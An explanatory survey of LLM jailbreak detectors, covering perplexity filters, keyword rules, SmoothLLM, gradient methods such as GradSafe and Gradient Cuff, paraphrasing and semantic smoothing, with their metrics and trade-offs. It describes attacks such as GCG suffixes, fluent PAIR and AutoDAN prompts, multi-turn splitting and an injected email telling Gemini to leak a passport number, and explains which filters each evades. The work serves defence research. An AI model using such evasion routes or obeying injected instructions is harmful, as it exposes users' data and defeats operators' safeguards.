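# Surface-cue and gradient-based jailbreak defences: how they work, what they cost and how they compare

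## What jailbreak detectors look at and how they are scored

A jailbreak prompt is worded to make a large language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak detector is a program that tries to recognise such prompts so that the model's operator can block them. One family of detectors examines the prompt as text, checking how improbable its wording is or whether the attack still works after a few characters are changed. Another family examines gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if its weights or input changed slightly. Most published tests of both families use open models with seven or eight billion weights, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. The results may not carry over to the leading systems of late 2026, which are far larger.

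### Tokens, loss and gradients

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, gives the example "Thanks for all the", after which the model assigns a probability to "fish" and to every other possible next word.

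Suppose that a model has read "Thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 1/4, then "the" 1/2, then "fish" 1/8. (The numbers are invented.) The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token the model expected costs little and a surprising one costs a lot. For "fish" the loss is 2.08. The perplexity of a text is the exponential of the average loss over its tokens, or in the notation of Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*:

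$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{t}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right\}$$

The three tokens above have a perplexity of 4, as if the model had chosen each one from four equally likely tokens. Replacing "fish" with a token of random characters that has a probability of 1/8,000 raises the perplexity to 40. Perplexity filters rely on such jumps.

Training uses the same loss. Developers have the model predict each next word in a body of text and use gradient descent to reduce the error (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025). The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For example, if raising one weight by 0.01 lowers the loss on "fish" from 2.08 to 2.05, the gradient for that weight is about −0.03 / 0.01, or −3. A full gradient holds one such number for every weight in the model.

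Backpropagation calculates the gradients for all of a model's weights in two passes, whereas nudging billions of weights one at a time would take billions of runs. The forward pass runs the model from input to output and gives the loss, and the backward pass works through the same calculation in reverse to give the gradients. *Forward Propagation, Back Propagation, and Computational Graphs*, in Dive into Deep Learning, sets out both steps. In training, developers use the gradient to decide how to change the weights, but a detector calculates it without changing them. For example, in *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) pair the user's prompt with the answer "Sure" and calculate the gradient of the loss on that answer. They found that on certain weights the gradients for harmful prompts resemble one another, while those for harmless prompts do not.

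### Jailbreaks and the attacks used in tests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, typically with a sentence beginning "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a transformation $T$ that turns a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ into a disguised one, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge (a person, a program or another model) finds that the model's answer to $P_j$ fulfils $P_{harm}$. The judge compares the answer with the original request because the disguise may have made the request's wording unrecognisable.

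A handful of attacks recur in the tests. GCG (2023), the standard suffix attack, adds a machine-optimised and usually unreadable string to a harmful request. AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP automatically rewrite the request as a readable prompt. Encoding attacks put the request into another notation, such as Base64, which writes data as letters and digits. Translation attacks put it into a language that was scarce in the model's training text. Semantic jailbreaks work through their meaning and are written in fluent, ordinary language, often as a story or an appeal to authority.

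These kinds overlap, since PAIR and TAP mostly produce semantic jailbreaks. "Scarce" is also relative, since the translation set in *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) consists of German, French, Swedish and simplified Chinese. An attacker can also spread a request over several turns so that no single message looks harmful. Sheta and Masoudi (2026) point out in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* that most detectors were validated only on single prompts.

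Some test sets contain few disguised prompts. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and one of their two benchmarks, XSTest, consists of short, direct questions. A detector can do well on plain harmful requests and still miss disguised ones, so a high score on XSTest is weak evidence that it can detect disguised prompts.

### Surface cues and gradients

Surveys sort detectors in several ways. Padakandla, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *SafeQuant*, divide defences into "surface-level" methods, which analyse superficial characteristics of the input, and "model-intrinsic" methods, which use the model's internal representations. They put perplexity filters, rephrasing and panels of judge models in the first group, and GradSafe and Gradient Cuff in the second. They also say that surface-level methods often fail against attacks written in natural language, so their label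 "surface-level" is partly a criticism. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish "prompt-level" from "model-level" defences. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) uses four groups and separates gradient methods from those that monitor other internal signals.

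Surface-cue and gradient-based detectors can be distinguished by the quantity they use to make a decision. Surface-cue detectors measure a property of the prompt's text, either how improbable it is or how fragile it is under small edits. Gradient-based detectors measure how a loss responds to small changes in the weights or the embeddings. Detectors that read the model's hidden activations belong to neither family, nor do guard models such as Llama Guard, which Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

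Perplexity is the first measure that is hard to classify, because it describes the text but only a language model can calculate it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, list it under "Gradient and Logit Analysis", next to GradSafe and Gradient Cuff (logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities). Yi and colleagues put it with the prompt-level defences, which suits it better because it measures how unusual the text is. Any language model that reports token probabilities can calculate it with only a forward pass. Hu and colleagues used the protected model in their comparison, but a different model would also work.

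Gradient Cuff is awkward in the opposite way, because it never runs a backward pass. Its loss is the "refusal loss", the probability that the model does not refuse a given prompt. Hu and colleagues estimate it by sampling several answers and searching them for phrases such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". No one can backpropagate through a keyword search, which gives only a yes or a no. So they do what the "fish" example did with one weight: they shift the prompt's embeddings slightly in random directions, estimate the refusal loss again each time, and divide the change by the size of the shift. The procedure looks a good deal like SmoothLLM, a surface-cue defence that randomly alters characters in copies of the prompt and takes a vote among the answers. But the second step of Gradient Cuff compares a rate of change with a threshold, and a rate of change in a loss is a gradient however one obtains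 it. (The first step, which rejects a prompt if more than half the sampled answers are refusals, involves no gradient at all.)

The test is hard to apply to at least one recent detector. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) describes a method that searches for noise to add to the token embeddings and checks whether the model then refuses. The method is similar to SmoothLLM, but it perturbs embeddings instead of characters.

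| Defence | What it measures | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Improbability of the prompt | Token probabilities from any language model |
| SmoothLLM | Answers to randomly altered copies of the prompt | Repeated queries to the protected model |
| GradSafe | Similarity of the prompt's gradient to a stored "unsafe" gradient | The model's weights |
| SafeQuant | Positions of the largest gradients, which a trained classifier then sorts | The model's weights |
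| Gradient Cuff | Share of refusals, then the size of an estimated gradient | The model's embedding layer |

Who can use each defence depends on the requirement in the last column. A company that rents a model through an online interface can put a perplexity filter or SmoothLLM in front of it, but cannot run GradSafe. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, likewise class the perplexity filters and SmoothLLM as suitable for models whose internals are inaccessible, and GradSafe and Gradient Cuff as unsuitable. This restriction does not apply to the developer of a closed model, who holds its weights and can run such a detector on it, as Hu and colleagues note of Gradient Cuff. Padakandla and colleagues therefore overstate the restriction when they describe their own method as limited to open-source models and doubt that it applies to GPT-4 or Claude.

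### Counting hits and mistakes

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of attacks that a defence stops. The false refusal rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts that the defence blocks. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer despite the defence.

Published detection rates are not all measured the same way. Hu and colleagues count an attack as stopped if Gradient Cuff flags it or if the model itself refuses. They report an average detection rate of 74.3% over six attacks on Vicuna, and the remaining 25.7% is the attack success rate. Without any defence, the attack success rate was 76.7%, so Vicuna alone refused 23.3% of the attacks and Gradient Cuff added 51 percentage points. Wang and colleagues measure the detector separately with a "pass guardrail rate", the share of attacks that the detector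 lets through regardless of how the model responds.

The choice of judge matters as much. A keyword search counts any answer without a phrase like "Sorry" as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless to the attacker. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the answers instead, the success rate dropped from 76.7% to 46.4% against undefended Vicuna, and from 25.7% to 13.0% with Gradient Cuff. Gradient Cuff lowers the success rate under both judges, but success rates from different judges cannot be compared directly.

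Zhang and colleagues combine model and detector failures by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks that escape detection. The product equals the rate of undetected jailbreaks only if an attack's success is independent of whether it is detected. That may well not be the case, since a prompt written to evade a detector can become less effective against the model.

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks. Unlike the detection rate and the false refusal rate, it depends on how common attacks are in the test set. Xie and colleagues report a precision of 0.856 and a recall (detection rate) of 0.950 for GradSafe on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. This means GradSafe flagged 190 of the unsafe prompts and about 32 of the safe ones, a false refusal rate of nearly 13%. Real traffic contains far fewer attacks. If 100 out of 100,000 prompts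 are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and blocks 5% of harmless prompts will stop 95 attacks and 4,995 harmless prompts, so its precision is under 2%. The F1 score, which several papers use as a headline figure, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it also depends on how common attacks are.

### Setting the threshold

Most of these detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a score becomes a block. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts, so a detection rate means little without the false refusal rate. Hu and colleagues ran Gradient Cuff on harmless queries from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and chose the threshold that kept refusals within a fixed limit. With a limit of 1%, the detection rate on Vicuna was 53.6%, including the model's own refusals. With a limit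 of 5%, it rose to 74.3%, while the false refusal rate on fresh queries rose from 1.0% to 3.4%.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) instead used harmful prompts to set the threshold of their perplexity filter. They set it at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of undisguised harmful requests, so that the filter would flag only text with a higher perplexity than all of those. The filter flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions across five models, or 9% when it checked the text in short windows. Jain and colleagues measured this false refusal rate after setting the threshold, whereas Hu and colleagues had limited it in advance.

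Researchers often compare detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. The result depends on which harmless prompts are used. Sheta and Masoudi tested an adapted version of GradSafe on human-written multi-turn jailbreaks. Its AUROC was 0.98 against harmless conversations that a language model had generated on topics such as cooking and travel, but 0.76 against real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. The threshold they had chosen on the generated conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

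## Perplexity: treating improbable text as a sign of attack

A perplexity filter runs each prompt through a language model and blocks it if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. The method is based on the assumption that attacks are improbable text and harmless prompts are not. GCG suffixes fit this assumption well because the optimiser picks tokens for their effect on the model's answer, regardless of whether they make sense together, and the result is usually gibberish. People who want a recipe or help with an essay mostly write predictable sentences.

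Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, not how harmful it is. A plainly worded request for help with a burglary has low perplexity and passes the filter, so the model itself still has to refuse it.

### Dilution and windows

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so ordinary text can mask a strange suffix. Suppose that a request of 40 tokens has a perplexity of 20, and that a suffix of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 2,000 follows it. The average loss is log 20, or 3.00, on the request and log 2,000, or 7.60, on the suffix. For the whole prompt this gives

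$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left\{\frac{40 \times 3.00 + 20 \times 7.60}{60}\right\} = \exp(4.53) \approx 93$$

A filter with a threshold of 100 would let this prompt through, although a third of it is gibberish. If the same suffix followed a 400-token request, it would raise the perplexity only from 20 to about 25.

Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into ten-token windows and blocks it if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold. In the example, a window wholly within the suffix still has a perplexity of 2,000, and one with five tokens on each side of the boundary has a perplexity of 200. However, a single odd phrase can now get a long, otherwise ordinary prompt blocked.

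### The filters of 2023

Jain and colleagues tested both filters on GCG attacks against five open models with six or seven billion parameters, using each model to calculate the perplexity of the prompts sent to it. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. The windowed filter caught every attack on all five models, and the whole-prompt filter did the same except on ChatGLM, where it caught 99%.

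The windowed filter wrongly refused an average of 9% of everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval test set, with rates ranging from 2.5% on ChatGLM to 16% on Guanaco. Some of that spread may come from basing the threshold on the single most improbable AdvBench request, since one unusual request can shift it. Jain and colleagues rounded the average to one in ten and called it "untenable" for a filter that discards what it flags. They thought perplexity was more useful as a first check, with flagged prompts passed to another defence.

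Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. They generated 1,407 GCG prompts, and nearly 90% scored above 1,000. All scored above 200 except some in which the optimiser had left its placeholder suffix unchanged, and those did not work as attacks. For comparison, they collected about 175,000 harmless prompts, including reading-comprehension questions, coding tasks and messages people had sent to GPT-4. Some of these scored ten times higher than the attacks, so any threshold low enough to catch GCG would also block some harmless prompts.

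Many of the harmless prompts with the highest perplexity were very short, whereas a GCG prompt is always fairly long because the attack adds a suffix to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens, using LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. Such a classifier can treat a perplexity of 1,500 as normal in a prompt of three tokens but suspicious in one of sixty. Including length also helps because a suffix of fixed size raises perplexity less in a longer request, so the threshold for suspicion should fall as the request grows.

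On the test set, the classifier scored 94.2% on F2, a version of the F1 score that gives recall more weight than precision. A plain threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks and, judging by the published scores, wrongly refused only about one of some 26,000 harmless prompts. But most of those prompts came from curated datasets, which are tidier than what people type into a chatbot, and Alon and Kamfonas wanted more data from real conversations.

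Both studies date from the months after GCG appeared, when machine-made attacks could be expected to look like gibberish. Jain and colleagues tried to make GCG's attacks more fluent by adding low perplexity to the optimiser's goals. Once a fifth of the attacks could pass the windowed filter, the attacks worked no better than the plain harmful request. They warned that stronger optimisers might change this, and later ones did.

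### Attacks in probable text

Jailbreaks written by people never fitted the premise that attacks are improbable text. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 in their test set, because the prompts were readable and their perplexities were in the same range as those of ordinary text. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 trials of semantic attacks.

Automated attacks have since become readable as well. In their 2024 survey, Yi and colleagues noted growing interest in low-perplexity attacks because so many defences filter out high-perplexity ones. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) compared 1,012 suffix attacks with 1,012 harmless prompts on six open models. The attacks came from five methods, with only 200 from GCG. Whole-prompt perplexity separated attacks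 from harmless prompts about as well as chance, with an AUROC within 0.04 of 0.5 on every model.

That result is partly due to the design. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks, and real traffic would probably be easier to separate. But the overlap is real, since they found enough matching prompts in two public collections. Measuring perplexity over windows helped only a little. The best windowed filter had an F1 score of 0.74 on Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.67 for flagging every prompt in a set that is half attacks.

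Their own detector replaces perplexity with entropy. Perplexity reflects how surprising the actual tokens were, while entropy measures how uncertain the model was before it saw each one. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observed that fluent suffixes often raise this uncertainty and keep it raised, even when each token is plausible. They take the typical entropy from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions at the start of every conversation, and express the entropy at each of the user's tokens as a deviation $Z_t$ from it. The detector then keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

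$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

Suppose the deviations are 0.5, −0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9. The running totals are then 0.5, 0, 1.0, 2.2 and 3.1. With a threshold of 3, the detector raises an alarm at the fifth token. It estimates that the suffix began at the third token, because the total was last at zero on the second. A lasting rise in entropy accumulates in the total, while the effect of a brief spike soon fades.

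This method reached an F1 score of 0.82 on Llama 2 7B and beat the best windowed filter on all six models. About 80% of its alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters. But it looks for a change partway through a prompt, which a semantic jailbreak written in one consistent style may not contain.

### The test on Gemini

Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on Gemini, a large commercial model, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies an attack related to jailbreaking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or other data that the model will retrieve while working for a user. In the tests, the hidden instructions told Gemini to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter examined the retrieved text, and the researchers set its threshold to flag 1%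 of harmless text.

On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the filter caught 75% of the attacks from Beam Search, which adds a string of random-looking tokens. It caught none of those from Actor Critic and TAP, which write their instructions in natural language. That is what the premise would predict. The results on Gemini 2.0 were worse:

| Attack | Kind of text | Success without a defence | Success with the perplexity filter |
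|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | Natural language | 96.8% | 65.4% |
| Beam Search | Random-looking tokens | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| TAP | Natural language | 100% | 99.8% |

Beam Search got through almost every time on Gemini 2.0, although it was the one attack that the filter had caught on Gemini 1.5. A change in measurement may explain this. For Gemini 1.5, Shi and colleagues counted the share of attack strings that the filter flagged. For Gemini 2.0, they reported the success rate of each method's single best string on 500 test conversations. A filter that catches most strings does well on the first measure but fails on the second if even one effective string has low enough perplexity. The second measure is closer to the actual risk, because an attacker who can reuse a string needs only one. The drop for Actor Critic is harder to explain, since its text is fluent.

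These attackers had optimised their strings against an undefended model and did not try to get past the filter. The filter's performance also depends on its settings. Shi and colleagues got the best results with windows of 20 tokens, whereas Jain and colleagues had found that ten worked best on average.

### Harmless prompts in improbable text

A harmless prompt can have a high perplexity for many reasons. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" one of 1,045. The extra letter raises the perplexity above 1,000, roughly the threshold that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas. Even the correct sentence scores fairly high, because a short text gives the model little context for predicting each word.

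Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity scores particularly among short prompts that contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. Shi and colleagues add web addresses to the list, and doubt that one threshold and window size can suit every topic. Some one-word messages in Alon and Kamfonas's data, such as "Yes", "Continue" and "thanks", had no perplexity score because the calculation predicts each token from earlier ones, and a lone token has none. Such messages make sense only as replies, so a filter that reads each message separately will misjudge them or need a special rule.

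False refusals also depend on which model computes the perplexity. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English web pages, so it may assign low probability to text that a newer model, trained on more languages, would predict easily. Using a newer model would probably reduce false refusals of Finnish prompts, for example, but typos and random identifiers in code would remain unpredictable.

Perplexity filters are still in use, however. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a documentation page for the company's NeMo Guardrails software, describes two of them, both based on a larger version of GPT-2. One calculates the perplexity of the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words and blocks the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65. According to NVIDIA, it catches 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and flags 0.04% of harmless prompts. But NVIDIA guaranteed that detection rate by setting the threshold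 at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so the rate doesn't show how well the filter detects new ones.

NVIDIA's other filter flags long, fluent prompts rather than improbable ones. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and blocks the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79. A prompt with a length of 1,000 and a perplexity of 10 scores 100, so it is blocked. The idea makes sense for hand-written jailbreaks, which often set up an elaborate scenario, but many harmless prompts are also long and fluent. The filter catches 31% of jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of harmless prompts, including many that resemble system prompts. NVIDIA warns that both filters produce significantly more false positives on code and non-English text.

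### Keyword rules and linguistic features

Keyword rules, the simplest surface-cue filters, block any prompt that contains a listed word or pattern, whatever its perplexity. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested nine patterns typical of role-play, encoded text and commands to ignore earlier instructions. On Mistral-7B, the attack success rate fell from 50% to 35%, or from ten to seven of the 20 attack prompts. Their automatic judge was also unreliable, since it counted some refusals that contained curly apostrophes as successful attacks.

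An attacker can evade a fixed list of words by rephrasing a prompt, and the list can flag harmless prompts that contain a listed word. Even filters built on large language models sometimes flag harmless prompts for this reason. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that terms such as "bomb" and "Nazi party" could trigger them in historical or medical discussions.

Keywords are more useful for narrowing down a very large collection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for hidden instructions in more than 1.2 billion web pages, where calculating perplexity would have been impractical. The researchers searched for known phrases and their variants, then checked every match by hand. False matches gave them more to read, whereas in a live chatbot each one would cause a refusal. The manual check could not recover instructions whose wording was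 not on the list.

Other detectors score broader features of the language and use a classifier to identify jailbreaks from the scores. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* applies this approach to 2-Sigma, a platform on which medical students interview simulated patients. Six annotators rated 2,302 student messages for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. The researchers trained small BERT-type language models to predict each rating from the text, then trained ordinary classifiers to recognise jailbreaks from the four predicted scores. An operator can look at the scores to see why the system flagged a message, which a single perplexity figure does not allow.

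The researchers held back 281 messages from 11 conversations for the final test. The most accurate classifier, a random forest, was right on 90% of them. Since 220 of the messages were harmless, a program that never flagged anything would have been right on 78%. The random forest caught 50 of the 61 jailbreaks and flagged 17 harmless messages, a false refusal rate of nearly 8%. When the researchers used the annotators' own ratings instead of predicted ones, it caught 55 jailbreaks and flagged 14 harmless messages, so automating the ratings made the classifier somewhat less accurate.

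These figures are not comparable with detection rates for GCG or PAIR, because "jailbreak" has a much wider meaning on this platform, including unprofessional and off-topic behaviour such as asking a patient whether there are any clowns in the family. But the errors resemble those of perplexity filters. The classifiers missed students who politely asked the system for the answers, because their messages were professional and medically relevant. The classifiers also flagged an unfinished sentence ("Jimmy you have any kind") and friendly banter that the annotators considered harmless.

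## Altering the prompt: perturbing, rewriting and erasing

A perplexity filter checks a prompt as written, while other surface-cue defences change the prompt and observe the effect. Most rely on the assumption that an attack is fragile, so that a few typos or a change of wording will break it but leave an ordinary request intact. Erase-and-Check relies instead on the assumption that an attack is localised, so that deleting one stretch of the prompt leaves a plainly harmful request for a filter to catch. GCG attacks fit both assumptions because the suffix is finely tuned and separate from the request.

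### Random edits and a vote

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured how fragile GCG suffixes are, then built a defence on that fragility. Unaltered, the suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. When the researchers changed 10% of the characters in each suffix at random, the success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of edit. Changing a character usually makes the model split the surrounding text into different tokens, so one edit can replace several of the tokens the optimiser chose.

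The operator of a chatbot doesn't know whether a prompt contains a suffix, or where it starts. SmoothLLM therefore edits the whole prompt, in four steps:

1. It copies the prompt $N$ times, usually no more than 20.
2. It changes $q$% of the characters in each copy at random. A "swap" replaces scattered characters with random ones, a "patch" replaces one unbroken run, and an "insert" adds random characters between the existing ones.
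3. The protected model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbroken, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

SmoothLLM has no refusal message of its own, so when it stops an attack, the user sees the model's answer to one of the garbled copies of the prompt. That answer is usually a refusal, because the garbled suffix no longer works. SmoothLLM therefore only helps if the model would refuse the request without the suffix.

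A tie counts as safe, so with two copies the attack has to succeed on both. With two copies and 10% swaps, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, swaps kept the rate below 1% on both models.

With four or fewer copies of the prompt, changing 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured attack success rate than changing fewer. This rise was partly a judging error, because the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some judges count such a reply as a jailbreak. Text that garbled is also of no use to an honest user.

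### What the vote guarantees

SmoothLLM comes with a certificate, which depends on a definition. Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k-unstable* if the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed, and works whenever fewer have. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the random edits break the attack in any one copy. The probability that SmoothLLM stops the attack is then

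$$P(\text{stopped}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Each term is the probability that the edits break the attack in exactly $t$ of the $N$ copies, and the sum runs over every value of $t$ that wins the vote.

With nine copies, the edits must break the attack in at least five. If $\alpha$ is 0.7, the terms for five, six, seven, eight and nine copies are 0.17, 0.27, 0.27, 0.16 and 0.04, so SmoothLLM stops the attack with a probability of about 0.90. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the same sum gives only about 0.10, which is worse than the 0.30 from a single edited copy without a vote. As the number of copies grows, the probability of stopping the attack approaches 1 if $\alpha$ is above one half and 0 if it is below.

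The value of $\alpha$ depends on how many of the edits land in the suffix. Suppose that the prompt has $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the suffix, and that SmoothLLM swaps $M$ of them. Ignoring the small chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character,

$$\alpha \approx \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,m_S)} \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i} \bigg/ \binom{m}{M}$$

This is the chance that at least $k$ of the $M$ edits fall inside the suffix. (The paper prints $\binom{M}{i}$ where $\binom{m_S}{i}$ belongs. That must be a slip, because the probabilities would not add up to 1.)

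The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a suffix of 95. An edit rate of 10% changes 16 characters, and on average about nine of them fall in the suffix. If eight changes to the suffix are needed to break the attack, $\alpha$ is about 0.8, and a vote over ten copies stops the attack about 99% of the time. Halving the edit rate to 5% changes only eight characters, and all eight would have to fall in the suffix, so $\alpha$ drops below 0.01 and the vote almost never stops the attack.

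The sharp threshold at $k$ is an idealisation, as Robey and colleagues acknowledge, since which characters change surely matters as well as how many. Nobody knows $k$ for an attack that has yet to appear, so an operator can use the formula to calculate the protection only for an assumed $k$, not for real traffic. The probability also applies to a single submission. If SmoothLLM stops a prompt 90% of the time and makes fresh edits on each attempt, an attacker who submits it ten times has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

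SmoothLLM also lowered PAIR's success rate, although the certificate was not designed for PAIR's readable prompts. The rate roughly halved on Vicuna and GPT-4 and fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Nothing in the certificate's formula explains so large a difference. GPT-3.5 may already have been closer to refusing those prompts, in which case a little noise would have been enough to make it refuse.

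### Changing the tokens but not the text

Random typos can damage a harmless request as well as an attack, so several defences try to alter the prompt while keeping its meaning. Retokenisation, the lightest of these edits, changes only how the text is divided into tokens. A tokenizer normally builds long tokens by merging shorter pieces that often occur together. Jain and colleagues made it skip some of these merges at random, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". They reasoned that a GCG attack depends on a particular combination of tokens, whereas a model can understand an ordinary sentence in smaller pieces because it has seen enough misspelt and broken words in training.

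Skipping 40% of the merges worked best, reducing the success rate of GCG from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. However, the models also complied with slightly more harmful requests that carried no attack, 11% instead of 6% for Vicuna and 33% instead of 31% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues concluded that the models' safety training had taught them to refuse normally tokenised requests, and that some of it did not carry over to broken tokens. An edit can therefore weaken the model's refusals as well as the attack, which is a risk for any defence that feeds the model unusual text.

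### Paraphrasing

Paraphrasing changes far more. Another language model rewrites the prompt, and the protected model sees only the rewritten version. A paraphraser is unlikely to copy a string of gibberish token for token, so the suffix should disappear or at least lose its effect. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT do the rewriting and compared three rates of compliance:

| Model | GCG attack | GCG attack, paraphrased | Plain harmful request |
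|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the advantage the suffix gave the attacker. It helped little on Alpaca because that model complied with 95% of harmful requests even without the suffix, which left few refusals for the attack to overcome or the defence to restore. The small improvement on Alpaca came from cases where ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt and returned its refusal instead. An attacker may therefore have to get past the safety training of two models.

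Paraphrasing also made the answers worse, lowering AlpacaEval quality scores by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Occasionally ChatGPT answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then took that answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Paraphrasing suits Jain and colleagues' idea of a second defence for flagged prompts, because a user whose prompt is wrongly flagged then gets a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

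### Backtranslation

In backtranslation, the protected model first answers the prompt as usual. If it does not refuse, a language model reads the answer and writes a request that could have led to it. The protected model then receives this inferred request, and if it refuses, the defence refuses the original prompt too.

The attacker can influence the inferred request only through the answer. If the answer gives instructions for picking a lock, the inferred request will probably be for those instructions, whatever suffix or story the original prompt contained. This may give backtranslation an advantage over a paraphraser, which works from the original prompt and may reproduce its disguise. But a story that shapes the answer can also carry over into the inferred request, and a poor guess about what the user wanted could lead the defence to refuse a harmless prompt.

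### Semantic Smoothing

Robey and colleagues suggested replacing SmoothLLM's typos with paraphrases, and all four of them later worked on a defence that does so. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, kept the copying and voting but used seven kinds of rewriting:

- correcting the spelling and grammar
- putting the verbs into the past tense
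- replacing verbs and nouns with synonyms
- translating the prompt into French, with a request to answer in English
- summarising it
- paraphrasing it
- laying it out as a formatted document

The protected model rewrites the prompt itself, so this step needs no second model. Sampling makes each rewrite slightly different, so the vote covers different versions of the prompt.

No single rewrite suits every prompt. Correcting the spelling removes much of a GCG suffix but barely changes a well-written story, while a summary can remove part of the story, but also details that an honest user cares about. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt. During training, each choice scored +1 if it led the model to refuse an attack or answer a harmless prompt correctly, and −1 otherwise.

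They tested the method on Vicuna-13B, using attacks prepared against the undefended model for 50 harmful requests. The last column below shows the share of explicit requirements, such as "use no capital letters", that the model met on harmless prompts.

| Rewriting | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| Spelling correction | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% |
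| Paraphrase | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |
| Summary | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| Random choice of the seven | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% |
| Learned choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

In the same test, SmoothLLM with swaps stopped every GCG suffix attack but let through 46% of PAIR's readable attacks and 56% of AutoDAN's. Meaning-preserving rewrites are thus no better than swaps against suffixes. Summaries and the learned choice did much better than swaps against readable attacks, although at least a fifth of these attacks still worked.

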